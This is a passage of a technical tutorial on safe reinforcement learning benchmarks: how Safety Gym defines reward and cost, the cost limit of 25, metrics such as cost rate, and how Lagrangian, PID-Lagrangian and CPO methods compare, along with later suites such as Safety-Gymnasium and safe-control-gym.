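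Over many steps, these small rewards add up to the total distance gained toward the goal, whatever path the robot took. A goal that starts 1.5 metres away is worth about 2.2, of which 1.2 is for progress and 1 for arrival. The robot earns the same reward for reaching it whether it cuts through a hazard or goes around, but going around takes more steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and a new goal follows each success, so a robot that takes detours reaches fewer goals, which creates the task's trade-off between reward and safety.

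The code then computes the cost. For each hazard of radius $R$, it measures the distance $h$ from the robot's centre to the hazard's centre, and if $h$ is less than $R$ it adds $R - h$ to a sum. If the robot's centre is 0.15 metres from the centre of a hazard of radius 0.2 metres, for example, that hazard adds 0.05. By default, the code replaces any positive sum with 1, so the cost is the same whether the robot's centre is just inside the edge of a hazard or at its middle. Since only the robot's centre counts, part of its body can be over the circle without adding to the cost.

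The environment then returns the 60-number observation, the reward of 0.02, a flag that is true only if the episode has ended, and the `info` dictionary. Here `info` contains `{'cost_hazards': 1.0, 'cost': 1.0}`. The first entry is the cost from hazards and the second combines all kinds of cost. In the benchmark environments the combined cost is also either 0 or 1, so a robot on Goal2 that touches a vase while inside a hazard incurs a cost of only 1 for that step.

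The robot incurs a cost while it is touching a vase and for as long as the vase keeps moving, but not once the vase comes to rest, even in the wrong place. Pressing a wrong button also incurs a cost, except during the first ten steps after a correct press. Without this pause, the robot would usually incur a cost right after a correct press, because a different button becomes the goal while the robot is still touching the old one.

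### Cost in the `info` dictionary

Programs written for OpenAI Gym, the earlier toolkit whose interface Safety Gym copies, require exactly these four return values. Gym environments use `info` for extra details that ordinary learning algorithms ignore, so Ray and colleagues could run unmodified PPO and TRPO on the suite.

The drawback is that if a student means to train a constrained agent but the code never reads `info['cost']`, the program runs without an error and the learning curve for return looks excellent. The student may notice the mistake only on plotting the cost or watching a video, where Safety Gym draws a red sphere around the robot on every unsafe step.

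Someone who builds a custom environment can make a similar mistake earlier. Adding hazards to a room, giving the robot a lidar ring to detect them, and counting them as a cost are three separate settings, and the last two are off by default. The README gives an example with four hazards and four vases in which only the hazards have a cost, so the robot can knock over every vase and still incur no cost. If the hazards have a cost but the lidar ring is off, the agent incurs a cost for entering hazards it cannot detect.

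Other developers had to write extra code to expose the cost. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020) wraps each environment so that the reward becomes a list of three numbers: the ordinary reward, the cost with a minus sign, and a 1 if the robot reached its goal on that step. The wrapper also fills in missing entries in `info`, because Safety Gym adds some keys only when the corresponding event happens. Otherwise, a program that looked up `goal_met` on a step when the robot hadn't reached its goal would crash.

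Horizon Robotics also corrected for the way episodes end. Safety Gym sets its end-of-episode flag when the 1,000 steps run out, just as it would if something had ended the task. An algorithm that treats the flag as a true ending will learn to assign no value to later steps, although the robot could have kept collecting reward. The wrapper stops each episode one step early, before the flag is set.

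In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues made cost a separate return value, so a program has to receive the cost explicitly even if it never uses it.

### The limit of 25

None of the 27 environments contains a cost limit, because Ray and colleagues left that to the designer. The algorithm determines what the limit applies to, so one researcher can limit the average cost per episode and another can use the same environment to limit the average over only the worst tenth of episodes.

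The researchers had to choose a cost limit for their experiments, and they set the average episodic cost limit to 25 in every constrained run, for all three robots, all three tasks and both levels. The paper gives no reason for this choice. In the package, the number appears only as the default limit in the function that calculates benchmark scores. Many later experiments kept this limit.

The same limit requires a much larger cost reduction on some tasks than on others. OpenAI's README points to a file of reference costs from unconstrained PPO, and in zifanwu's copy these range from 30.0 on DoggoPush1 to 311.9 on DoggoButton2. To meet a limit of 25, an agent with the same costs as PPO would have to reduce them by 17% on the first task and 92% on the second.

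Leaving the limit out of the environment also leaves the algorithm's author to match it to the algorithm's own way of adding up costs. Before training on Safety Gym, zifanwu's code converts a limit on the plain sum into one on the discounted sum, using

$$d_\gamma = d \cdot \frac{1 - \gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)\,T},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs. With $d = 25$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the converted limit is 2.5.

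### Return, episodic cost and cost rate

Before 2019, researchers had no agreed way to compare safety during training. Achiam and colleagues judged plots of cost by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often an agent entered a bad state over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues favoured counting, and proposed three measurements for each training run:

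- the average episodic return, $J_r$
- the average episodic cost, $J_c$, which has to stay within the limit
- the cost rate, $\rho_c$, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps.

Average episodic return and average episodic cost describe the policy at a given point in training, and the comparison uses their final values. The cost rate covers the whole training run, including every accident the agent had while learning, and does not use separate test episodes.

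An episode in Safety Gym normally has 1,000 steps, so 25 unsafe steps per episode correspond to a cost rate of $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$. A run with a cost rate at or below 0.025 met the limit on average over all of training. The final policy can meet the limit even if the run did not. In the earlier example, the robot's episodic cost was 100 for 200 episodes and 20 for the next 800, which gives a cost rate of 0.036 even though the later episodes were within the limit.

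Ray and colleagues call the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" but defend it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened per step. Unlike a total, it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It also counts all cost, not only the part above the limit, and multiplying it by the episode length gives a number that can be compared directly with the limit.

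They concede that comparing runs of different lengths is imperfect, because a long run can average away a bad start. If the robot above continues at a cost of 20 per episode, its cost rate falls to 0.025 after 3,200 episodes and to 0.0216 after 10,000, the length of the 2019 training runs for Point and Car. The first 200 episodes did the same damage in each case. For a real robot, the total cost would be more useful when the damage cannot be undone.

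Ray and colleagues also admit that cost rate hides oscillation. Suppose one agent incurs a cost of 25 in every episode, while another alternates between equally long stretches at 0 and 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025. The paper describes the unstable run as clearly less desirable but still considers cost rate a good measure on balance. The older practice of looking at the plots would have distinguished the two runs. The second agent's final episodic cost also depends on luck, because the agent passes if training stops during a stretch at 0 and fails if training stops during one at 50.

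### Comparing two agents

Ray and colleagues rank agents by two rules, but note that other rules may suit other situations. Under the first rule, every agent that meets the cost limit beats every agent that does not. For example, an agent with a return of 5 and a cost of 24 beats one with a return of 20 and a cost of 26. A Point robot that never moves on Goal1 also beats the agent with a cost of 26, because it starts outside the hazards and incurs no cost.

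The dominance rule applies to two agents that both meet the limit and have trained for the same number of steps. One dominates the other if it is better on either return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. For example, an agent with a return of 15 and a cost rate of 0.030 dominates one with a return of 12 and the same cost rate. If a third agent has a return of 18 and a cost rate of 0.045, there is no dominance between it and the first agent, and the researcher has to decide whether the extra return justifies the higher cost rate.

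Once both agents are within the limit, final episodic cost no longer affects the comparison, so an agent with a final cost of 5 has no advantage over one with a final cost of 24 except through the cost rate. This follows from Safety Gym's premise that safety requirements have a saturation point.

A robot that stays still throughout training has a cost rate of zero, so no agent that ever entered a hazard can dominate it, however high that agent's return. Dominance therefore can't identify the most useful safe agent without a judgement about how much return is enough. The two rules also don't rank agents that break the limit against each other.

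### Normalised scores

Returns and costs vary too much between tasks for a plain average to mean much, so Ray and colleagues divide each by a reference value from unconstrained PPO on the same task. Writing $J_r^E$, $J_c^E$ and $\rho_c^E$ for PPO's return, episodic cost and cost rate in environment $E$, the three scores are

$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^E}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\, J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\, J_c^E - d)}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E}.$$

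The middle score, the normalised violation, measures how far an agent exceeds the cost limit compared with PPO. If PPO's episodic cost is 50, the agent's is 30 and the limit is 25, the normalised violation is $(30-25)/(50-25) = 0.2$. An agent with a cost of 25 or less scores 0. The constant $\varepsilon$, set to one millionth, serves only to prevent division by zero or a negative number.

The scores are then averaged over environments and over random seeds, which are the starting numbers that determine the chance events in a run.

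An algorithm's average violation should be zero, or close enough that noise could explain the difference. Among algorithms that meet this standard, one dominates another if it has both a higher average return and a lower average cost rate.

An algorithm can have an average violation near zero and still exceed the limit on some tasks. If it stays within the limit on 17 tasks and has a normalised violation of 0.5 on the eighteenth, the average is 0.028. The normalisation also weights the tasks very unequally. With the reference costs in zifanwu's copy, an agent with an episodic cost of 30 has a normalised violation of about 1.01 on DoggoPush1 but only 0.017 on DoggoButton2, although it exceeds the limit by five unsafe steps on both.

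The formula breaks down if the limit is higher than PPO's cost. With a limit of 30, PPO already meets the limit on DoggoPush1, so the denominator becomes one millionth. An agent with a cost of 31 would then have a normalised violation of a million, which would far outweigh the other 17 tasks. A researcher who wants to try looser limits across the whole suite needs a different score or has to report each task separately.

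Computing time limits how many researchers can use all 18 tasks. In the 2019 experiments, each run took 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo, so training one algorithm once on every task takes 720 million steps, and repeating this with three random seeds takes 2.16 billion. For researchers with less computing time, Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six tasks called SG6: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. SG6 includes every robot, every type of task and both constrained levels, and training once on each of its tasks takes 150 million steps. Doggo accounts for two thirds of those steps, so a student with a single computer will probably start with Point.

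## The 2019 baseline results and the algorithms learners reproduce

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on the 18 constrained tasks as baselines for later research. PPO and TRPO ignored the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added an adjustable penalty for it, and CPO built the limit into each TRPO update. The two Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit but lost most of the return, while CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task. CPO's result was surprising because Achiam, one of the three researchers, had introduced the method two years earlier with experiments in which it controlled cost better than a Lagrangian method.

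### The Lagrangian method

A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. At $\lambda = 0.5$, each unsafe step cancels half a point of reward. Reaching a goal 1.5 metres away in PointGoal1 earns about 2.2 points, so the robot does better to skip the goal if reaching it takes five or more unsafe steps.

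If $\lambda$ never changed, this would be the fixed fine from the self-driving car example. Achiam and colleagues showed that the useful range of fixed penalties can be narrow. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but penalized it for leaving a smaller safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

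A Lagrangian method searches for the right price during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe a version that repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. The algorithm averages the episodic cost over the batch and updates the multiplier.
3. Two value networks, one for reward and one for cost, help estimate how much more reward and how much more cost than usual each action led to. Writing these advantages as $A_r$ and $A_c$, the algorithm combines them into $(A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$.
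4. PPO or TRPO updates the policy, using the combined advantage in place of the ordinary one.

The update in the second step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the multiplier's learning rate. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.01 and the limit is 25. If the batch has an average cost of 60, the excess is 35 and $\lambda$ rises by 0.35 to 0.85. If the next batch has an average cost of 20, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 to 0.80. The maximum with zero matters when the agent is well within the limit, because a negative $\lambda$ would pay the agent for unsafe steps.

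Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the policy updates from growing with the multiplier. At $\lambda = 9$, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9, so the agent learns mostly to avoid cost.

The limit $d$ affects the update for $\lambda$ but not the update for the policy, since subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best. Some tutorials, including OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, therefore leave $d$ out of the combined objective. A learner who derives the update for $\lambda$ from that shorter formula will get a rule that raises $\lambda$ whenever there is any cost.

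### Why the cost overshoots

The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. It therefore peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and the large penalty then pushes the cost well below it.

A simple model shows the effect. In it, a policy fully trained with multiplier $\lambda$ has a cost of $\max(0, 100 - 50\lambda)$, so the correct multiplier for a cost limit of 25 is 1.5. Because PPO and TRPO take small steps, each update moves the policy's cost only a fifth of the way to the fully trained cost for the current $\lambda$. With the same starting numbers as before, the updates go as follows.

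| Updates so far | $\lambda$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 49.5 |
| 7 | 2.04 | 22.1 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 13.5 |
| 17 | 1.32 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 1.39 | 28.8 |

After three updates $\lambda$ has reached the right value, but the cost is still 49.5, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. By the time the cost is under the limit, $\lambda$ is more than a third too high. The agent is then more cautious than necessary for about ten updates, $\lambda$ falls too far, and the cost goes over the limit again. With the batches of 30,000 steps that Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car, these 20 updates would take 600,000 steps.

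Overshoot can also begin late in training, when the agent learns something new. In one run that Achiam and colleagues report, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting with a very high multiplier doesn't solve this, because the multiplier will have come down by the time the agent discovers the new behaviour. For the simplest robot, a starting value of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could reduce the return substantially.

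### Constrained policy optimization

CPO also puts a price on cost, but it calculates a new price at every update instead of adjusting the old one. Each update looks for the policy with the highest predicted return that meets two conditions. The policy must lie within the trust region, so its average KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$ must be at most $\delta$, and its predicted cost must be within the limit:

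$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d.$$

The left-hand side is called a surrogate because it stands in for the new policy's true cost. It uses the new policy's actions but the states the old policy visited, since the agent has data only for those states.

Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of weights. CPO therefore treats the return and the surrogate cost as straight-line functions of the weights $\theta$:

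$$\max_\theta\; g^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^\top H (\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of return and cost, $c = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the limit, and $H$ measures how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction.

For example, take a policy with two weights, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the changes to them. Suppose the trust region is the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$, the predicted return rises by $4x_1 + 3x_2$ and the predicted cost by $10x_1$. The current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, so the cost may rise by 5. Without the cost limit, the best step is $(0.8, 0.6)$, which raises the return by 5 and the cost by 8. CPO's step is about $(0.5, 0.87)$, which raises the return by 4.6 and the cost by 5.

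Straight-line approximations are accurate only for short steps, so CPO then checks the proposed step against the surrogate itself. If the surrogate rises by $10x_1 + 8x_2^2$, the proposed step would add 11 to the cost. CPO shortens the step until it passes the check. At half its length, the step adds 4.

Sometimes no allowed step can meet the cost limit. If the current cost were 40, the policy would have to reduce it by 15, but no step in this trust region reduces the predicted cost by more than 10. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as possible.

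Achiam and colleagues proved that if an update solves the surrogate problem exactly, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions, in absolute value, in any state. This is what they mean by a guarantee of near-satisfaction. The guarantee can be very weak, though. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 140. With an indicator cost, the discounted sum can never be more than 100, so in this case the guarantee rules out nothing.

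The practical algorithm also estimates all its quantities from samples, which the proof does not cover. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and added that probability to the cost as a safety margin.

### The results on 18 tasks

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm on each task with three random seeds, for a total of 270 runs. The table gives normalised scores (unconstrained PPO is 1), averaged over all 18 tasks under the limit of 25.

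| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but its final policies still had 59% of PPO's excess over the limit. Under the rule that any agent within the limit beats any agent outside it, CPO ranks last of the three. The Lagrangian methods' violation scores are not exactly zero, as expected of algorithms that aim for the limit itself. Costs below the limit don't offset costs above it in the violation score, so even an agent whose cost averages 25 will score above zero if its cost fluctuates.

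TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate, so neither method dominates the other. Part of the difference in return comes from the underlying algorithms rather than the safety constraint. On the Point tasks, unconstrained TRPO's return was 1.436 times that of unconstrained PPO.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was about half of PPO's on level 1 but only 15% of it on the more crowded level 2. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 35% of PPO's to 13%.

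Results were worst on Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian's average return over the six tasks was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054. Unconstrained PPO and TRPO both learned to walk and reach goals with the same robot, so the robot's body alone doesn't explain the failure. A plausible explanation is that a robot that can barely walk runs into hazards before it has learned to earn much reward, so the multiplier rises and standing still becomes the best option. CPO earned 0.552 on Doggo, but its violation was 1.065, meaning it exceeded the limit by more than unconstrained PPO did.

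The experiment can't support fine distinctions between algorithms. Each algorithm had only three seeds per task, and the averages have no error bars. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned against treating the results as the best each algorithm can do. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam writes that reported differences between deep learning methods are often due to subtle, undeclared differences in tuning. Tuning could easily account for the gap between returns of 0.24 and 0.331. CPO's violation is harder to explain this way, since it was more than 20 times as large as that of either Lagrangian method over 54 runs each, and it was high for all three robots.

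### Why CPO did better in 2017

In the earlier experiments, a robot either ran in a circle without leaving a safe region or collected apples while avoiding bombs. Achiam and colleagues tested a point robot with five seeds, and a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid with ten. CPO quickly brought the cost to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often overcorrected or undercorrected.

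The 2017 and 2019 results for the Lagrangian method are more consistent than the change in ranking suggests. In 2017 the method already usually ended up within the limit, and the criticism was of its behavior during training. The 2019 comparison gave more weight to the final policy. CPO's results did change, since it kept to its limits in 2017 but not in 2019.

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and concluded that the new tasks were harder. Achiam argues more specifically that the error was probably in the surrogate cost, which was within the limit, as it should have been, while the true cost was not. This could happen if a small change to the policy takes the robot to parts of the room it rarely visited before. The surrogate covers only the old policy's states, so it leaves out hazards in the new ones.

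CPO does not correct this kind of error because it does not accumulate past violations. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the surrogate's prediction is always 5 too low. Starting at a cost of 25, CPO chooses an update predicted to leave the cost unchanged, but the cost rises to 30. The next update is predicted to reduce the cost by 5, but the cost stays at 30. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until the measured cost fell to 25, whatever the source of the error. This would explain the difference between the methods, though the 2019 experiment did not test it.

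The 2019 version of CPO also omitted the network that predicted unsafe states, and with it the safety margin. In 2017, CPO nearly kept to the limit without this network, so its absence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The network may matter more on harder tasks, but Ray and colleagues did not run CPO with it on Safety Gym.

Researchers continue to build on CPO. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from CPO's update. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a 2025 method by Milosevic and colleagues that builds the cost limit into the trust region, so the policy takes more cautious steps as it approaches the limit. C-TRPO still needs a recovery step for policies that are already unsafe.

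### Safety Starter Agents and Spinning Up

OpenAI released its code for the five algorithms as Safety Starter Agents. The PPO version came from *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course that Achiam wrote for OpenAI in 2018. It uses early stopping, which ends the updates on a batch once the policy has moved too far. Most versions of PPO instead use extra terms that discourage large changes, and this difference matters when comparing results.

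According to Achiam, the course has a short introduction to the terms and theory, an essay on becoming a researcher, a reading list, coding exercises, and short, self-contained programs for six algorithms. The six include TRPO and PPO but no constrained method. By 2021, more than 5,500 people had starred the code on GitHub and more than 1,200 had forked it.

A learner who has worked through the course's PPO program can turn it into PPO-Lagrangian by adding a second value network for the cost and a line that updates $\lambda$ after each batch, and by using the combined advantage in place of the ordinary one. CPO takes much more work because it needs a solver for the constrained step, the check that shortens the step, and the recovery rule. A mistake in any of these can look like the approximation error that CPO has even when implemented correctly. Ji and colleagues found that later implementations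 of CPO differ widely in the costs they reach.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments with the ordinary Lagrangian method. Their solution came from control engineering, where a controller adjusts an input, such as the power of a heater, to keep a measurement at a target. The ordinary multiplier adds up all past differences between the cost and the limit. Engineers call this integral control, and on its own it is prone to such oscillation.

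The standard remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its rate of change. After each batch, the algorithm computes

$$\Delta = J_c - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + \Delta), \qquad \partial = \max(0,\, J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}}),$$

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big),$$

where $J_c^{\text{prev}}$ is the cost of the previous batch. The designer chooses the three weights $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary method, with $K_I$ as its learning rate.

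In the earlier simple model, let $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = 0.02$, and let $I$ start at 50, so the integral term again starts at 0.5. The first batch has a cost of 60, so $\Delta$ is 35 and $I$ becomes 85. The new multiplier is $0.7 + 0.85 = 1.55$, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary method. As the cost approaches the limit, the proportional term shrinks and the multiplier falls early. The cost drops below 25 after seven updates, as before, but its lowest value is 23.1 instead of 13.5, and it never rises above 25.1 again.

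The derivative term can act before the cost exceeds the limit. If the cost rises from 10 to 18 under a limit of 25, the ordinary Lagrangian method lowers the multiplier because the agent is still within the limit. With $K_D = 0.1$, the derivative term adds 0.8 to the multiplier. It responds only to increases in cost, so it doesn't impede decreases.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four environments that together covered all three robots. On DoggoGoal2, raising the ordinary method's learning rate far enough removed the oscillations but also lowered the return. On DoggoButton1, a high learning rate made the multiplier jump between extremes, so the agent alternated between learning almost only about reward and almost only about cost, which may explain the lower return. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at a moderate learning rate and kept the return high. In all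 four environments, it also reduced the total excess over the cost limit during training for every learning rate below about 0.1.

They also made the method less sensitive to reward scale. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the correct $\lambda$ becomes 10 times as large and settings that used to work no longer do. To correct for this, they rescaled the cost's part of each update to match the size of the reward's part. On PointGoal1, learning curves for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 then became almost identical.

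Stooke and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art on Safety Gym, but these are only roughly comparable with the 2019 results. They kept the 2019 limit of 25 on PointGoal1 and raised it to 50 on CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and to as much as 200 on DoggoButton1. Their policy network also had a memory of earlier observations, which the 2019 networks lacked. Doggo's good returns under the higher limits do not show that it can learn to walk safely under a limit of 25.

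*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning. In its test with a car driving to a goal, the average safety cost during training was lower with PID (13.72) than without it (16.65), but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID, compared with 64 without. The case for PID is strongest when the ordinary multiplier oscillates badly, which a learner can check by plotting $\lambda$ and the cost together.

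### World models and the scores of 2026

All the methods so far learn about hazards by running into them. Ray and colleagues pointed out that an agent with neither a memory of past experience nor a model of its environment has to keep having accidents to learn from them. They expected agents with a memory or a model to do better.

SafeDreamer, which Huang, Ji and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known attempt to apply this idea in Safety-Gymnasium. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, including the reward and the cost. The agent can then try out actions in the model and learn from simulated accidents. Huang and colleagues combined this with a Lagrangian method and reported costs close to zero on several tasks. The agent still needs real experience to train the model, so accidents may have happened during training even when the final cost is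 low.

More recent work has also improved on model-free methods. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced FCPO in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. FCPO penalizes only cost above the limit and restricts how far the policy moves in each update. The researchers compared it with CPO, PID-Lagrangian and two other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. Each entry below gives the return, then the cost.

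| Task | CPO | PID-Lagrangian | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 19.98 / 26.45 | 9.44 / 28.62 | 21.28 / 29.80 |
| CarGoal | 22.50 / 30.33 | 12.15 / 24.62 | 23.95 / 31.36 |
| PointCircle | 87.03 / 15.02 | 86.60 / 46.91 | 96.18 / 13.70 |
| CarCircle | 37.32 / 64.67 | 35.58 / 35.03 | 38.69 / 16.11 |
| Ant | 3,031 / 14.32 | 3,271 / 29.97 | 3,336 / 17.12 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,844 / 20.96 | 3,002 / 2.18 | 3,053 / 5.14 |
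| Swimmer | 39.49 / 26.67 | 41.26 / 23.16 | 147.43 / 19.38 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 / 0.16 | 6,408 / 36.50 | 6,620 / 5.92 |

FCPO had the highest return on all eight tasks and met the limit on six. It missed the limit on the two Goal tasks, and none of the five methods met it on PointGoal. Varying FCPO's penalty between 5 and 40 made little difference, which fits the earlier point that a penalty on only the excess just has to be large enough. The comparison did not include SafeDreamer.

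CPO met the limit on four tasks and PID-Lagrangian on three, so the 2019 ranking did not hold here either. But this is weak evidence for a new ranking, because the table shows one trained agent per method, tested under ten seeds. On PointGoal, CPO's cost varied by about 26 between tests, so its average of 26.45 could easily have come out below the limit of 25. The published figures also seem to contain a mistake, since CPO and another method, P3O, have identical results on CarCircle to the last digit.

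These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2019. Safety-Gymnasium rebuilt the Goal tasks, and Safety Gym's 18 benchmark tasks did not include the Circle or running tasks. The cost limit can also differ. In the experiments by Chirra and colleagues, the best agent that knew the true cost earned more reward with Point than FCPO did, but its limit was 40.

A finished agent's score can depend on how it is tested. Agents pick their actions partly at random during training, but Sun and colleagues turned this randomness off for their final tests. FCPO's return on PointCircle was about 48 during training and 96 in the tests. The researchers attribute the increase to removing the randomness, though doing so made almost no difference on PointGoal.

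## Safety-Gymnasium and the other replacements for Safety Gym

OpenAI has archived both Safety Gym and Safety Starter Agents. The code is still online, but OpenAI plans no updates, and the software it depends on has changed. Three later suites offer similar tasks on newer software, though each changed what a researcher can test.

### Installing the 2019 code

Safety Gym controls the MuJoCo simulator through mujoco-py, an OpenAI package for calling MuJoCo from Python. According to Ji and colleagues, mujoco-py has had no updates or support since 2021. OpenAI's page for the package, *mujoco-py*, now labels it deprecated and directs new users to MuJoCo's official Python package. Safety Gym can't simply switch to that package because its code calls mujoco-py directly.

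To install mujoco-py, a student downloads an old version of MuJoCo, unpacks it into a particular folder, and compiles part of the package. Apple's default compiler lacks a feature that the package needs, so Mac users may have to install a second compiler and add nine lines of settings. On Linux, missing graphics libraries often cause errors. OpenAI dropped Windows support in version 2.0.2.0.

The algorithms also need TensorFlow 1, an old version of Google's machine learning library, which runs only on Python 3.7 and earlier. Python 3.7 stopped receiving security fixes in 2023. Ji and colleagues also list two crashes caused by the old version of NumPy, Python's standard package for numerical arrays.

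*Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2023) describes one team's failed attempts to extend Safety Gym. The researchers first tried to import a simple robot arm from OpenAI Gym, which should have worked because both packages use MuJoCo. They gave up because of the many dependencies and the need for old versions of Python and TensorFlow. They also failed to connect Safety Gym to a different simulator, and finally built their own environment in PyBullet, a free simulator.

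Students' laptops differ, so a teacher could face several of these problems at once. The practical solution is to prepare one Linux server or container (a packaged copy of a complete working system) with all the old versions installed. Students can then run the 2019 experiments, but they will be learning a version of TensorFlow they are unlikely to use again. By contrast, MuJoCo's *Python Bindings* gives a single command, `pip install mujoco`, that installs both the official package and the simulator.

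### Bullet-Safety-Gym

MuJoCo was proprietary software when Safety Gym came out. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) moved similar tasks to PyBullet so that anyone could run them for free. By the time Gronauer's report appeared, DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the source code, which largely removed the original reason for the project.

The suite combines four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged Ant) with four tasks. Reach is similar to Safety Gym's Goal. Circle and Gather come from the 2017 experiments with CPO. In Run, the robot earns reward for running down a corridor and incurs a cost for leaving it or going too fast.

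Gronauer measured safety only at the end of training. The intended use was to train a policy in simulation, where accidents do no harm, and then move it to a real robot. The agents' actions became gradually less random during training, and the final tests used no randomness.

Under these conditions CPO met the limit on 13 of the 16 tasks, although it had exceeded the limit on nearly every task in 2019. Gronauer attributes the improvement to the fading randomness, whereas Achiam had suggested that CPO failed because its cost predictions were wrong. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The tasks were different, and Gronauer tried a grid of settings for each task and kept the best of those that met the limit, which helps any algorithm look safe. TRPO-Lagrangian also met the limit on 13 tasks, and it outperformed the other constrained methods on 10.

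No single group of settings worked on every task, and results from just one can mislead, so Gronauer recommends comparing algorithms over a range of settings. Every algorithm violated constraints at some point during training, so Gronauer doubts that such methods are suitable for exploration with real robots.

The cost limits varied too: 0.2 for Gather, 10 for most Reach tasks and 25 for the rest. Episodes lasted from 250 to 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allowed the ball in Circle to be unsafe for 10% of a full episode, but the Ant for only 2.5%.

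Bullet-Safety-Gym has itself been archived, according to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, which directs users to Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym. The code also has three branches for different versions because the Gym interface changed, according to its PyPI page.

### safe-control-gym

Engineers usually design a drone's controller from its equations of motion. Safety Gym gives an agent only observations, rewards and costs, so researchers can't use it to compare engineering methods fairly with reinforcement learning. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built the *safe-control-gym* suite at the University of Toronto for that comparison.

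The suite has three systems: a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor drone that moves only up and down, and one that moves in a vertical plane. The first drone has the equation

$$\ddot z = \frac{T}{m} - g,$$

where $z$ is its height, $\ddot z$ its vertical acceleration, $T$ the total thrust, $m$ its mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The drone hovers when $T = mg$. The suite supplies such equations in symbolic form, so a controller can differentiate them and use them to plan ahead. Yuan and colleagues suggest this drone for teaching, and it is simple enough for a student to check by hand.

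Constraints are also explicit formulas. Each has the form

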